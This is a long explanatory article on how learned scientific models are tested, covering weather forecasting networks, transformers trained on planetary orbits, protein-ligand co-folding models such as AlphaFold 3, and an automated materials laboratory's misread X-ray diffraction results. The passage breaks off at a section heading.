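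The same failure would mislead a researcher who used a learned model to estimate how much forecasts could improve with better observations. Each further reduction in the starting error would appear to keep improving the forecast, whereas physics-based models show the gains shrinking. The failure could also make an ensemble overconfident if its members differed only by tiny changes to the starting state.

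Losing fine detail is serious for someone who needs the wind along a sharp front, but much less so for someone who needs the position of a large high-pressure area. Winds that are inconsistent with the pressure could cause errors in any later calculation that uses both.

These checks also do not reliably show which individual forecasts are wrong. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather's physical scores with its ordinary errors for each day of 2020. No physical score explained more than about 21% of the variation in the errors, and most explained less than 5%. A forecaster who used these scores each day to flag bad forecasts would miss many of them and wrongly flag many good ones.

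Drifts matter most in long simulations. If GraphCast's gain in water vapour continued at the same rate for a year, its atmosphere would hold about two thirds more vapour than it should. Climate researchers now train networks to imitate detailed physical simulations over decades, often after averaging the simulations' output onto a much coarser grid. Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry most about missing physics in these climate networks, and cite work in which simplified data-driven models with missing variables failed to reproduce how a system responds to a change in outside conditions. A climate projection has to get this response right, and the observations that could confirm it will not exist for decades.

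## Orbit prediction: does an accurate model contain the law of gravity?

Researchers can study whether a network will respond correctly to new conditions more easily with planetary orbits than with the climate, because physicists know the law behind the orbits and can simulate the right answer for any planet and star. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains that a model deserves more trust on problems whose answers are unknown if it does well on problems whose answers are known.

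Newton's law says that a star of mass $m_2$ pulls on a planet of mass $m_1$ at distance $r$ with the force

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Decades before Newton, Johannes Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses and could predict positions without using this law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns something like Newton's law or only a description like Kepler's.

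### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict each position of a planet from the earlier ones in 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The training data contained no masses, velocities or forces. On solar systems the transformer had not seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation they explain) above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

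A rule can predict positions very well without containing a force. A planet on a circular orbit at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun moves 30° a month. At the same distance from a star four times as massive, it moves 60° a month. The rule "move through the same angle as last month" correctly predicts the positions of both planets.

Suppose a developer adds a rule for the force, learned only from examples in our solar system, where the pull on each kilogram depends only on distance. For the planet of the heavier star, this rule gives the same pull as for the Earth, which is a quarter of the true value. A model that used Newton's law would calculate the star's larger mass from the planet's faster motion. Both models would score perfectly on positions, which is another case of underspecification.

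### The inductive bias probe

A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps between its examples in some ways rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would fill those gaps using the planet's state, which consists of the masses of the planet and the star and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. In two dimensions, the state is six numbers. Their inductive bias probe has five steps.

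1. Create 100 small tasks. In each, the right output is a different weighted sum of the six numbers, and there are 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task, which means continuing its training on those examples.
3. Give every copy the same new orbits and record its outputs.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the outputs are across the 100 tasks.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. If the transformer extrapolates from the state, it should treat the same pairs of orbits as similar.

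The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states, and different outputs for orbits with nearly the same state. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses gave much the same result.

### Fitting a formula to the predicted forces

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to output the force itself. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for other systems. They did this for five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

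$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which does not contain the distance at all. When the predictions came from an oracle that knew the state, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because all five samples were drawn at random from one test set and one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The search always returns some formula, and when no formula fits well, a different sample can easily produce a different formula. The formula above is also practically a constant, since no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The experiment does show that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, but the cosines are probably not evidence of how the model works.

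### Changing the inputs and the training

One reply is that the problem lies in how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% of the Earth–Sun distance wide, and gave the network a separate symbol for each bin. The symbols don't indicate which bins are close together, so the network has to learn this from examples. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained model and found that it had learned the bins' positions only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's representation of its bin had an $R^2$ of 0.86. Imprecise positions make it hard for a network to calculate a planet's distance from the star, and harder still to calculate the force.

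Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simulated ellipses, entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training to make the networks tolerate their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network could use, and tested how well a weighted sum of its internal numbers could recover the force and the ellipse's shape and orientation. With 100 past positions, they recovered the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, $R^2$ was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

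The reason is visible in the equation of motion. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec{a}_t$ is the acceleration, or force per unit of the planet's mass. A network that receives only $\vec{r}_t$ and $\vec{r}_{t-1}$ has to work out $\vec{a}_t$ to predict well. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

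However, this remedy depends on the simplification that all the stars in these simulations had the same mass. Two positions give a planet's distance and velocity but not the mass of its star, so under the same restriction, the transformer of Vafa and colleagues could not have told a light star from a heavy one. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a different training method recovered Kepler's law relating an orbit's frequency to its size, with an exponent of −1.4991 where the law has −1.5. But that form of the law also assumes a fixed central mass, and it describes the orbits without giving the force.

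The networks with longer inputs also predicted positions more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. A developer who picked the network with the best score on held-out orbits would therefore have discarded the one that computed the force. Liu and colleagues suspect that the discarded network would do better on unfamiliar kinds of orbit, but they did not test this.

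### Reading the force without retraining the model

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original kind of model did represent the force and that fine-tuning destroyed the representation. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network's parameters fixed and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the numbers in one of its later layers. On 50 tests with unfamiliar conditions, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw coordinates, so the network had made the force easier to recover. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05, and for Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

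Internò and colleagues trace the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had one solar mass. During this training, the network's later layers lost information about the planet's speed and distance. This may well explain the poor force predictions for our solar system. It does not explain the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on stars of many masses. Internò and colleagues also list a fine-tuning learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) of 0.001, five times the value that had worked best for Vafa and colleagues. Larger adjustments could have overwritten more of what the network had learned.

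The readout did not produce Newton's law either. The best formula that symbolic regression found for it was $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term, and in a simpler candidate the force grew with distance. The readout's correlation with the true force was only about 0.4 for Venus.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained four networks to predict simulated supernova explosions, and all four predicted poorly. A linear readout of the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning cut this to 18%. The fine-tuned network had evidently learned the energy from the new examples, so its lower error was not evidence that the original network contained that information.

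The inductive bias probe therefore measures how a model behaves after fine-tuning, which depends on the examples and settings used. Vafa and colleagues intended this, because they define a foundation model (a large model that users adapt to many tasks) as a learning algorithm and test how it learns. This is the right test for someone who plans to fine-tune the model, but it cannot show that the original network does not represent the force. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, overstate the evidence when they cite the orbit result as showing that such models fail to internalise Newtonian mechanics.

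### Testing whether the internal parts follow a law

A readout has the opposite weakness, because it can recover a quantity that the network contains but doesn't use. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show this with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They gave a controller the exact state and a perfect simulator to plan with, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. A readout still recovered the current state perfectly, but the controller performed worse and worse.

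Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose a different test for models that compress observations into an internal state and predict how it will change. The tester runs the model forward through a known series of actions without new observations, then checks whether the resulting internal state matches the one the model computes when it receives the observations. None of the three types of model they tested passed consistently, even on very simple tasks, and some controlled their task well despite poor internal predictions. For one model trained on 30 tasks, the match had almost no correlation with performance (−0.11). A model can pass the test even if its internal state omits part of the real state, so they also use readouts.

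In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) test whether a transformer follows the Doppler law. The transformer converts recordings of a walking person's movements into the signal that a radar would receive. Under the Doppler law, a body part moving towards the radar at speed $v$ shifts the signal's frequency by $2v/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength. They multiply all movement towards or away from the radar by a factor $\alpha$ and leave sideways movement unchanged. If the transformer follows the law, the average frequency shift in its output should also be multiplied by $\alpha$.

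To find which parts of the network produce this response, they run it on the original recording but replace the internal numbers in some components with those from the altered recording. If these components carry out the Doppler calculation, the output should change almost as much as if the whole recording had changed. Replacing the numbers in all the other components instead should have little effect. Nine of the network's 18 components reproduced 91% of its agreement with the law.

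This is better evidence that the network uses the velocity than a readout is, because changing the relevant components changes the output in the way the law requires. The evidence is still limited to an average frequency, so other features of the signal could be wrong. The location of a readout also does not reliably show where the calculation happens. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) disrupted each of the 30 blocks of a video-generating model in turn and found that influence on physical plausibility was spread across the network, not confined to a few layers.

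### Errors that a held-out test would miss

The held-out test is the better guide for someone who needs only the positions of planets like those in the simulation, since the probe predicts no errors that matter for that use. A researcher who planned to fine-tune the transformer on a few measurements of another quantity, such as the force, would have learned from the probe to expect errors. Held-out orbits could not have shown this, because a model can predict the next position correctly without getting the force right.

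Combining familiar forces can cause similar errors. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) trained models on systems with gravity, drag, springs or magnetic forces, one at a time, and tested them on systems with several forces at once. Models that fit each force well on its own did not necessarily predict the combinations accurately. Testing only on held-out data from the single-force systems would not have revealed these errors.

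It is less clear that a good score on the probe predicts success on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues examined this with networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. After fine-tuning, they measured whether a network gave the same output for identical boards and whether it gave different outputs for different boards. They then fine-tuned the networks on three new tasks, such as judging which colour had more tiles, and report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between a combined probe score and accuracy. They conclude that networks with better scores adapt better.

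However, they report the correlations without their signs, and recalculating them from the published scores gives negative values for all three tasks. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly affects this result, but the transformer shows the same reversal. Before training on Othello, it scored 0.71 for treating identical boards alike and 0.84 for telling different boards apart. After training, it scored 0.70 and 0.62, but its accuracy at judging which colour had more tiles rose from 75% to 96%. A developer who needs a model for a particular new task should therefore fine-tune it and test it on that task, including cases unlike the fine-tuning examples, such as planets around much heavier stars.

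## Predicting how drugs bind to proteins: tests with altered molecules

Most drugs work by settling into a pocket on a protein and changing what the protein does. Because two atoms cannot occupy the same space and like charges repel, researchers can alter a protein or a drug so that the two should no longer bind, then check whether a model's predicted position for the drug changes as it should. In tests published in 2025, leading models often kept the drug in the same place. But in 2026, two of the same models correctly placed about 70% of several hundred drug candidates in a viral protein.

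### What a co-folding model predicts

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, each with its own side chain. A co-folding model takes the amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, called the ligand, and predicts the position of every atom in both. The best-known is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024). The open-source Boltz models and Chai Discovery's Chai-1 have similar designs. All were trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

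These models start with atoms in random positions. At each of about 200 steps, the network estimates the finished structure and moves the atoms towards it. Different random starts can give different structures, so users generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence. The models also receive an alignment, a list of sequences from related proteins, which helps them predict how the chain folds.

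To score a prediction, testers line up the predicted and measured proteins and compute the root mean square deviation of the ligand's $N$ atoms:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\vec{r}_i - \vec{r}_i^{\text{ measured}}\bigr|^2}.$$

A prediction usually counts as correct if the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the predicted and measured positions of the ligand's atoms is below 2 ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. Because RMSD is a kind of average over all the atoms, it can hide a serious local error. If 27 of a ligand's 30 atoms are off by 0.5 Å and the other three by 5 Å, the RMSD is 1.65 Å, so the prediction counts as correct even though one chemical group is in the wrong place.

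The models output two main confidence scores. The first, pLDDT, predicts how closely an atom's distances to its neighbours would match the measured ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores above 70 indicate high confidence, and those above 90 very high. The second, ipTM, is the model's estimate of how well it has placed the molecules relative to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold for use in solution NMR* describes values above 0.8 as typical of high-quality predictions.

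Neither score is the probability that the ligand is within 2 Å, and the same value means different things in different models. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found that the ipTM cut-off that best separated right from wrong predictions was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, another model of this type. An ipTM of 0.9 therefore suggests a correct prediction if it comes from Chai-1 but an incorrect one if it comes from Protenix.

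### Clashes and impossible bonds

The simplest test is whether the predicted structure could physically exist. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) provides a set of such checks. Bond lengths and angles must be within 25% of their normal ranges, and the atoms of an aromatic ring must lie within 0.25 Å of a shared plane. The distance between any ligand atom and any protein atom must be at least 0.75 times the sum of their van der Waals radii, or about 2.4 Å for a carbon and an oxygen atom. The ligand must also keep its handedness, since a molecule and its mirror image can act as different drugs. The limits are loose enough that nearly all measured structures pass.

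Buttenschoen and colleagues applied the checks to five early learned models and to two classical docking programs, which search for a good fit using approximate physical rules. On an older set of 81 complexes, the learned model DiffDock had the best RMSD results, but the docking programs did better once predictions also had to pass the checks. On 308 newer complexes, the docking programs did better with or without the checks.

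Co-folding models are far more accurate than those early models but still make physically invalid predictions. Among predictions that Škrinjar and colleagues counted as accurate, only about 70% passed every check. The most common faults were atoms too close to the protein (23% of all predictions) and wrong handedness (16%). In *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied similar checks to whole complexes and found that for 26% of the targets from a 2022 prediction contest, none of five AlphaFold 3 samples was physically valid.

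They repair these faults while the model is still generating the structure. In the last 40 of the 200 steps, their method pushes apart the atoms that overlap most and corrects the ligand's bonds, rings and handedness. Each correction, which they call a projection, moves an atom by at most 0.45 Å. The network reverses about 92% of this movement at the next step, but the rest accumulates. Over the 40 steps, the overlap in the network's own estimates fell by 80% with the corrections and rose by 12% without them. When they corrected only the finished structure, a single correction left most of the faults in place, and repeating it until most were gone made the structures less accurate.

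With projection, every target in all five test sets had a physically valid structure. For Boltz-2, the share of targets with a valid structure rose from 50% to 100% on the PoseBusters set of multi-chain complexes. But the share of ligands within 2 Å of the correct position stayed at 62%, even when Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues counted the best of five samples, so the other 38% were physically valid but still in the wrong place.

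Passing the checks is also weaker evidence for a repaired structure, because the repair enforces almost the same rules that the checks test. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues therefore ran several independent checks and found no new damage, but they did not assess some other properties, such as strain from twisted bonds. An older repair method, which steers the model with physical penalties, can have a worse side effect. In one case it moved all five samples to the same physically plausible but incorrect position, which would have misled a user who took agreement between samples as a sign of certainty.

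### Altered pockets and altered drugs

Geometry checks cannot show whether a model relies on the forces that hold a ligand in place when it predicts the ligand's position. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this by removing those forces and running AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an earlier model with a different design.

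Masters and colleagues' main case was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged side chains in the protein's pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with phenylalanine, whose bulky ring should fill the pocket, and finally with amino acids of very different size and polarity.

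They also altered ligands. They replaced ATP's negative tail with one to three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. In a different protein, they added methyl groups one at a time to a glucose molecule, which made it bulkier and removed the hydrogen bonds that hold it. They ran physical simulations of each altered system to check what should happen, measuring how often the ligand stayed bound.

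| Alteration | Chance of being bound in simulation | Where the models put the ligand |
|---|---|---|
| ATP in CDK2, unaltered | 61% | All four put it in the pocket |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% | All four kept it in place |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold kept it in the pocket; the other two shifted it but kept it close |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four kept it in the pocket |
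| ATP with one positive group | 0% | Little change in any model |
| ATP with three positive groups | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out; the other two hardly moved it |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Chai-1 moved it out; the other three hardly moved it |
| Glucose, fully methylated | 0% | Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site; the other three moved it out |

Several predictions for altered pockets had overlapping atoms. The models gave similar results for MEK1, a protein whose structure with this ligand was not in their training data. Three of the four kept the ligand almost exactly in place after every change to the pocket, while the fourth, RoseTTAFold, had never placed it correctly.

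The simulations support most, but not all, of the verdict. ATP stayed in the glycine pocket 42% of the time, because it still touched the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way in, so a model that leaves it there is not clearly wrong. Masters and colleagues praise Chai-1 for moving the glucose out after a single methyl group was added, but in their own simulation it stayed bound 81% of the time, so the three models that hardly moved it were probably right. The simulations are also theoretical, and nobody made the altered proteins to test what they bind.

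To see how common the behaviour was, Masters and colleagues altered the pockets of 285 measured complexes in the same three ways and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly stayed in the same place after each alteration. The confidence score was little help in detecting these errors. Among complexes with a confidence above 80, the ligand was within 2 Å of its original position in 78% of unaltered cases and 42% to 52% of altered ones. In a review, *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, Lu and Huang (2026) cite a similar result, in which reversing the charges around ATP neither moved it nor lowered the confidence much.

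Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment is partly responsible. Changing 11 of the protein's roughly 300 amino acids probably won't change the list of related proteins that a search returns. Most of the model's input then stays the same and describes a family of proteins that bind ATP.

### Whether an impossible input is a fair test

One objection to the tests with altered pockets is that they penalise co-folding models on a task the models were never built for. No chemist would try to design a drug for a pocket lined with 11 phenylalanines. The models also train on complexes that exist, so every ligand in their training data binds to something. They have to place the ligand somewhere and cannot report that it would not bind. If a user specifies that ATP is bound to an altered CDK2, the original pocket may even be the best guess.

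This defence does not excuse the overlapping atoms, which are wrong whatever the question. It also does not cover the altered ligands, because chemists add methyl groups and change charges when they try to improve a drug. Supporting the argument would require evidence from real changes with measured effects.

Some of this evidence favours the models. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, tested Boltz-2 on p38α, a protein with two pockets. Given one drug alone, the model placed it in the first pocket with a probability of 99.97%. When a second drug that occupies the first pocket was also present, the model placed the original drug in the other pocket with a probability of 99.99%. Both placements match measured structures, but those structures were in the training data, so the model may have memorised them. It also missed most of the protein's own movement around the second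 pocket.

Hasyim found that Boltz-2 predicted a probably false position for the drug in MEK1, the protein that Masters and colleagues had used. Boltz-2's later training data included the measured structure of the drug bound to MEK1. The model assigned a probability of 92% to the measured position and 7.9% to a second one. No experiment has found the second position, and a physical energy calculation gave no sign that it is stable. In this position, a chemical group on the drug sits where a similar group sits in many MEK1 structures with other ligands, so Hasyim suspects that the model copied the position from those structures.

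In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested this more directly by making deliberately damaging mutations in 200 proteins. Even with 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20% changed, its average confidence score was 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. ESMFold, which uses no alignment, departed from its original predictions after far fewer mutations. This fits Masters and colleagues' explanation, but ESMFold also differs from AlphaFold 3 in other ways, and its changed predictions may not be correct.

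Most of these mutated proteins have never existed, so the objection about impossible inputs applies again. It is weaker for the 15 proteins in the study that switch to another fold when certain amino acids change. When Feldman and colleagues mutated those amino acids, AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original fold.

The fairest version uses only mutants that somebody has made and measured. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, collected 6,967 pairs of a normal protein and a mutant with one changed amino acid. To compare two structures $p$ and $q$ near amino acid $i$, they take its distances $d_{ij}$ to its $N$ neighbours and compute

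$$D_i(p,q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(d_{ij}^{\,p} - d_{ij}^{\,q}\bigr)^2}.$$

Repeated measurements of the same protein also differ slightly, so the average $D_i$ between mutant and normal structures is divided by the average $D_i$ between repeated measurements of the normal protein. A ratio near 1 means the mutation had no detectable effect, which was true of a large share of the mutants.

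Across all pairs, the correlation between AlphaFold 3's predicted deformations and the measured ones was about 0.55. For mutations that strongly deformed the protein, it fell to about 0.2. Keeping only predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90 did not help, and Boltz-2 gave similar results.

Selecting mutants by how much they changed can by itself lower a correlation, because it is selection by outcome, as with the record-breaking weather. But Liu and colleagues also tracked how much each mutation changed the protein's exposure to water. The correlation between this change and the deformation stayed near 0.6 for the same selected mutants, so selection is probably not the main cause. The change in exposure can't be used for prediction, because calculating it requires the measured mutant structure. The inertia that Masters and colleagues found with impossible pockets therefore also appears with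 real proteins, at least for changes in a protein's shape.

### Predicting complexes that nobody had published

A user with an ordinary drug and an unaltered protein mostly wants to know how often the prediction will be right. In early tests on the PoseBusters set, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å without being given the pocket's location, compared with 38% for DiffDock. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in that set closely resemble something in the training data.

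Runs N' Poses is a larger benchmark built from 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, when the training data of four models ended. Each complex has a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest match in the training data. The score multiplies how much of the pocket the two complexes share by how closely their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features.

The success rate of all four models rose steadily with similarity to the training data. A docking program given the measured protein structure did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the low-similarity cases were not physically harder. In the high-similarity cases, copying the position of the most similar ligand in the training data did almost as well as AlphaFold 3 when judged by RMSD alone. Training Boltz-2 on more than 25,000 additional structures made more of the test cases similar to its training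 data but did not discernibly improve its results on those that remained dissimilar.

By contrast, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, found no meaningful relation between AlphaFold 3's accuracy and how similar a ligand was to those in the training data. Mac1 is part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. While searching for drugs against it, their laboratories had measured the structures of 551 ligands in its pocket without publishing them, and 489 were clear enough to use as a reference. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a classical docking program placed 40%.

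Kim and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared how the ligands sit in the pocket. Molecules with different structures can sit in much the same way, and the Mac1 ligands share a few standard points of contact. Up to 326 Mac1 structures from the same research programme were also public before the training data ended, so the pocket was familiar in every case. The Mac1 result is therefore strong evidence that co-folding models can place new ligands in a well-studied pocket, which is useful to a team improving an existing drug, but it is weak evidence about pockets that nobody has studied.

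It also fits the altered-pocket tests better than it first appears. A few of the ligands force Mac1 to change shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of 19 backbone twists and none of 20 loop openings, but Kim and colleagues report that it often placed the ligand correctly anyway. A model that puts ligands in the usual pocket regardless of the pocket's exact shape will do well on Mac1, since all 551 ligands bind there.

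When the usual pocket is the wrong one, this habit causes errors. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of drug targets, from families missing from its training data. Its top-ranked prediction was within 2.5 Å in only 37% of cases. In 55 complexes the ligand was in the wrong place altogether, and the model often forced drugs that bind elsewhere into the main pocket. Of 84 other failures, physics-based docking found a good position among its top five suggestions in 45. (The study comes from Columbia University and Schrödinger, a company that sells the docking software.)

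Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and similarity to the training data, but they too compared sequences and chemical structures instead of positions in the pocket. The measure from Runs N' Poses explains errors well, but it requires the ligand's true position, which is known only after an experiment. Before then, a user could only estimate the measure from the prediction itself.

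### What the confidence scores can separate

For ligands that do bind, confidence was a moderately good indicator of whether a prediction was correct. In the Mac1 study, it ranked correct predictions above incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.76 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.75 for Chai-1 and Boltz-2. In Runs N' Poses, a cut-off on ipTM separated correct from incorrect predictions with 70–90% accuracy for Boltz-1 and below 75% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Škrinjar and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same collection of predictions, so these figures may be slightly too high. Confidence was less useful for choosing between 25 predictions of one complex, as the top-ranked prediction was usually not much better than a random pick.

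In the receptor study, more than 75% of predictions with an ipTM above 0.95 were correct. Drugs that the model had wrongly placed in the main pocket consistently scored below 0.80, so a cut-off of 0.80 would have caught those errors. But up to a quarter of the predictions above 0.95 were wrong, so a user who read 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right would have been overconfident.

The Mac1 ligand AVI-4225 is an example of a confident error. AlphaFold 3 gave it a pLDDT of 86 and Chai-1 an ipTM of 0.91, but every model and the docking program misplaced it. Part of the ligand resembles a molecule that Mac1 normally binds, and the models placed that part well, which probably explains the high scores. Comparing AlphaFold 3 with Chai-1 would often miss such errors, because the sizes of their errors correlated at 0.72 across the ligands. AlphaFold 3's errors correlated less with the docking program's,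 at 0.45, so docking is the better check on AlphaFold 3.

Confidence was much worse at predicting whether a molecule binds at all. Kim and colleagues took 2,340 molecules that docking had selected for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. Only 653 bound. The table gives each score's AUC for ranking molecules that bind above those that do not.

| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Docking score | Boltz-2 predicted binding strength |
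|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.46 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 |

The comparison somewhat favours docking because docking had chosen the molecules, but that does not explain why AlphaFold 3's confidence was close to guessing. Lu and Huang's explanation is that structure prediction models often train only on molecules that do bind, so their confidence describes the predicted position assuming that the molecule binds. Boltz-2 did better because it has a separate component that predicts binding strength. In the Mac1 study, that component's output barely indicated whether the position was right, with an AUC of 0.54.

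The same problem affects people who design new proteins to attach to a target and use AlphaFold 3 to choose which designs to make. Lu and Huang report that many designs above a recommended confidence threshold failed to bind in the laboratory. They also cite an analysis of 3,766 tested designs in which adding physics-based scores to the model's confidence helped separate designs that bound from those that did not.

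## New materials from an automated laboratory: when measurements are misread

Comparing a predicted structure with a measured one is a good test only if the measurement was interpreted correctly. In 2023, researchers in California reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Software had identified the compounds from X-ray measurements. Chemists who re-examined the measurements concluded that none of the compounds was new.

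### From a calculated energy to a reported compound

The laboratory, A-Lab, is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

1. A program picks targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. It looks for compounds that are missing from the main archive of measured inorganic structures, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), but should be stable according to their calculated energies. A target's energy may be at most 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom above that of the most stable competing compounds.
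2. Models trained on published recipes propose ingredients and a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
3. An instrument measures the product by X-ray diffraction for eight minutes.
4. A neural network identifies the compounds in the powder, and a second program fits the measured pattern to estimate how much of each there is. If the target makes up less than half of the powder, the software plans another recipe.

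A misread pattern can therefore also misdirect the next experiment.

The software measures the network's confidence by running it 100 times, each time with a random half of the connections in some layers switched off, and counting how many runs identify the same compound. The runs in this ensemble share their training data and list of candidates, so they can all make the same error. The team gave A-Lab no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so the network learned each target's pattern from the Materials Project's calculated structure.

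According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported success with 41 of 58 targets, or 71%.

### How software fits a diffraction pattern

A crystal consists of layers of atoms that repeat at regular distances. If the layers are a distance $d$ apart, X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$ reflect strongly only at angles $\theta$ that satisfy Bragg's law,

$$2d\sin\theta = n\lambda,$$

where $n$ is a whole number. In a powder the crystals point in all directions, so the instrument records a row of peaks, plotted against $2\theta$. As Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction*, the positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, their heights on which atoms sit where, and their widths on the size and strain of the crystals and on the instrument.

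To identify the compounds, software can use Rietveld refinement. It starts from a proposed structure, or several for a mixture, and calculates the pattern they would produce. It then adjusts the crystal dimensions, peak widths, background and amount of each compound until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. The usual measure of the remaining misfit is

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i^2}},$$

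where $y_i$ is the measured intensity at one angle, $\hat{y}_i$ is the calculated intensity, and $w_i$ is a weight that is larger where the measurement is more precise. An $R_{wp}$ below 10% usually indicates a good fit.

A wrong structure can also fit the X-ray pattern well. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51, so exchanging the two hardly changes the pattern. A less symmetrical structure has more adjustable parameters, so it is easier to fit to almost any pattern. *XMatcher* (2026) adds that a mixture can look like a convincing match to a single compound.

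$R_{wp}$ is also insensitive to small peaks, although one small peak may be all that distinguishes two structures. Because $R_{wp}$ combines squared errors, a missing peak that would give a value of 2% on its own raises an existing $R_{wp}$ of 10% only to 10.2%.

### Known compounds that looked new

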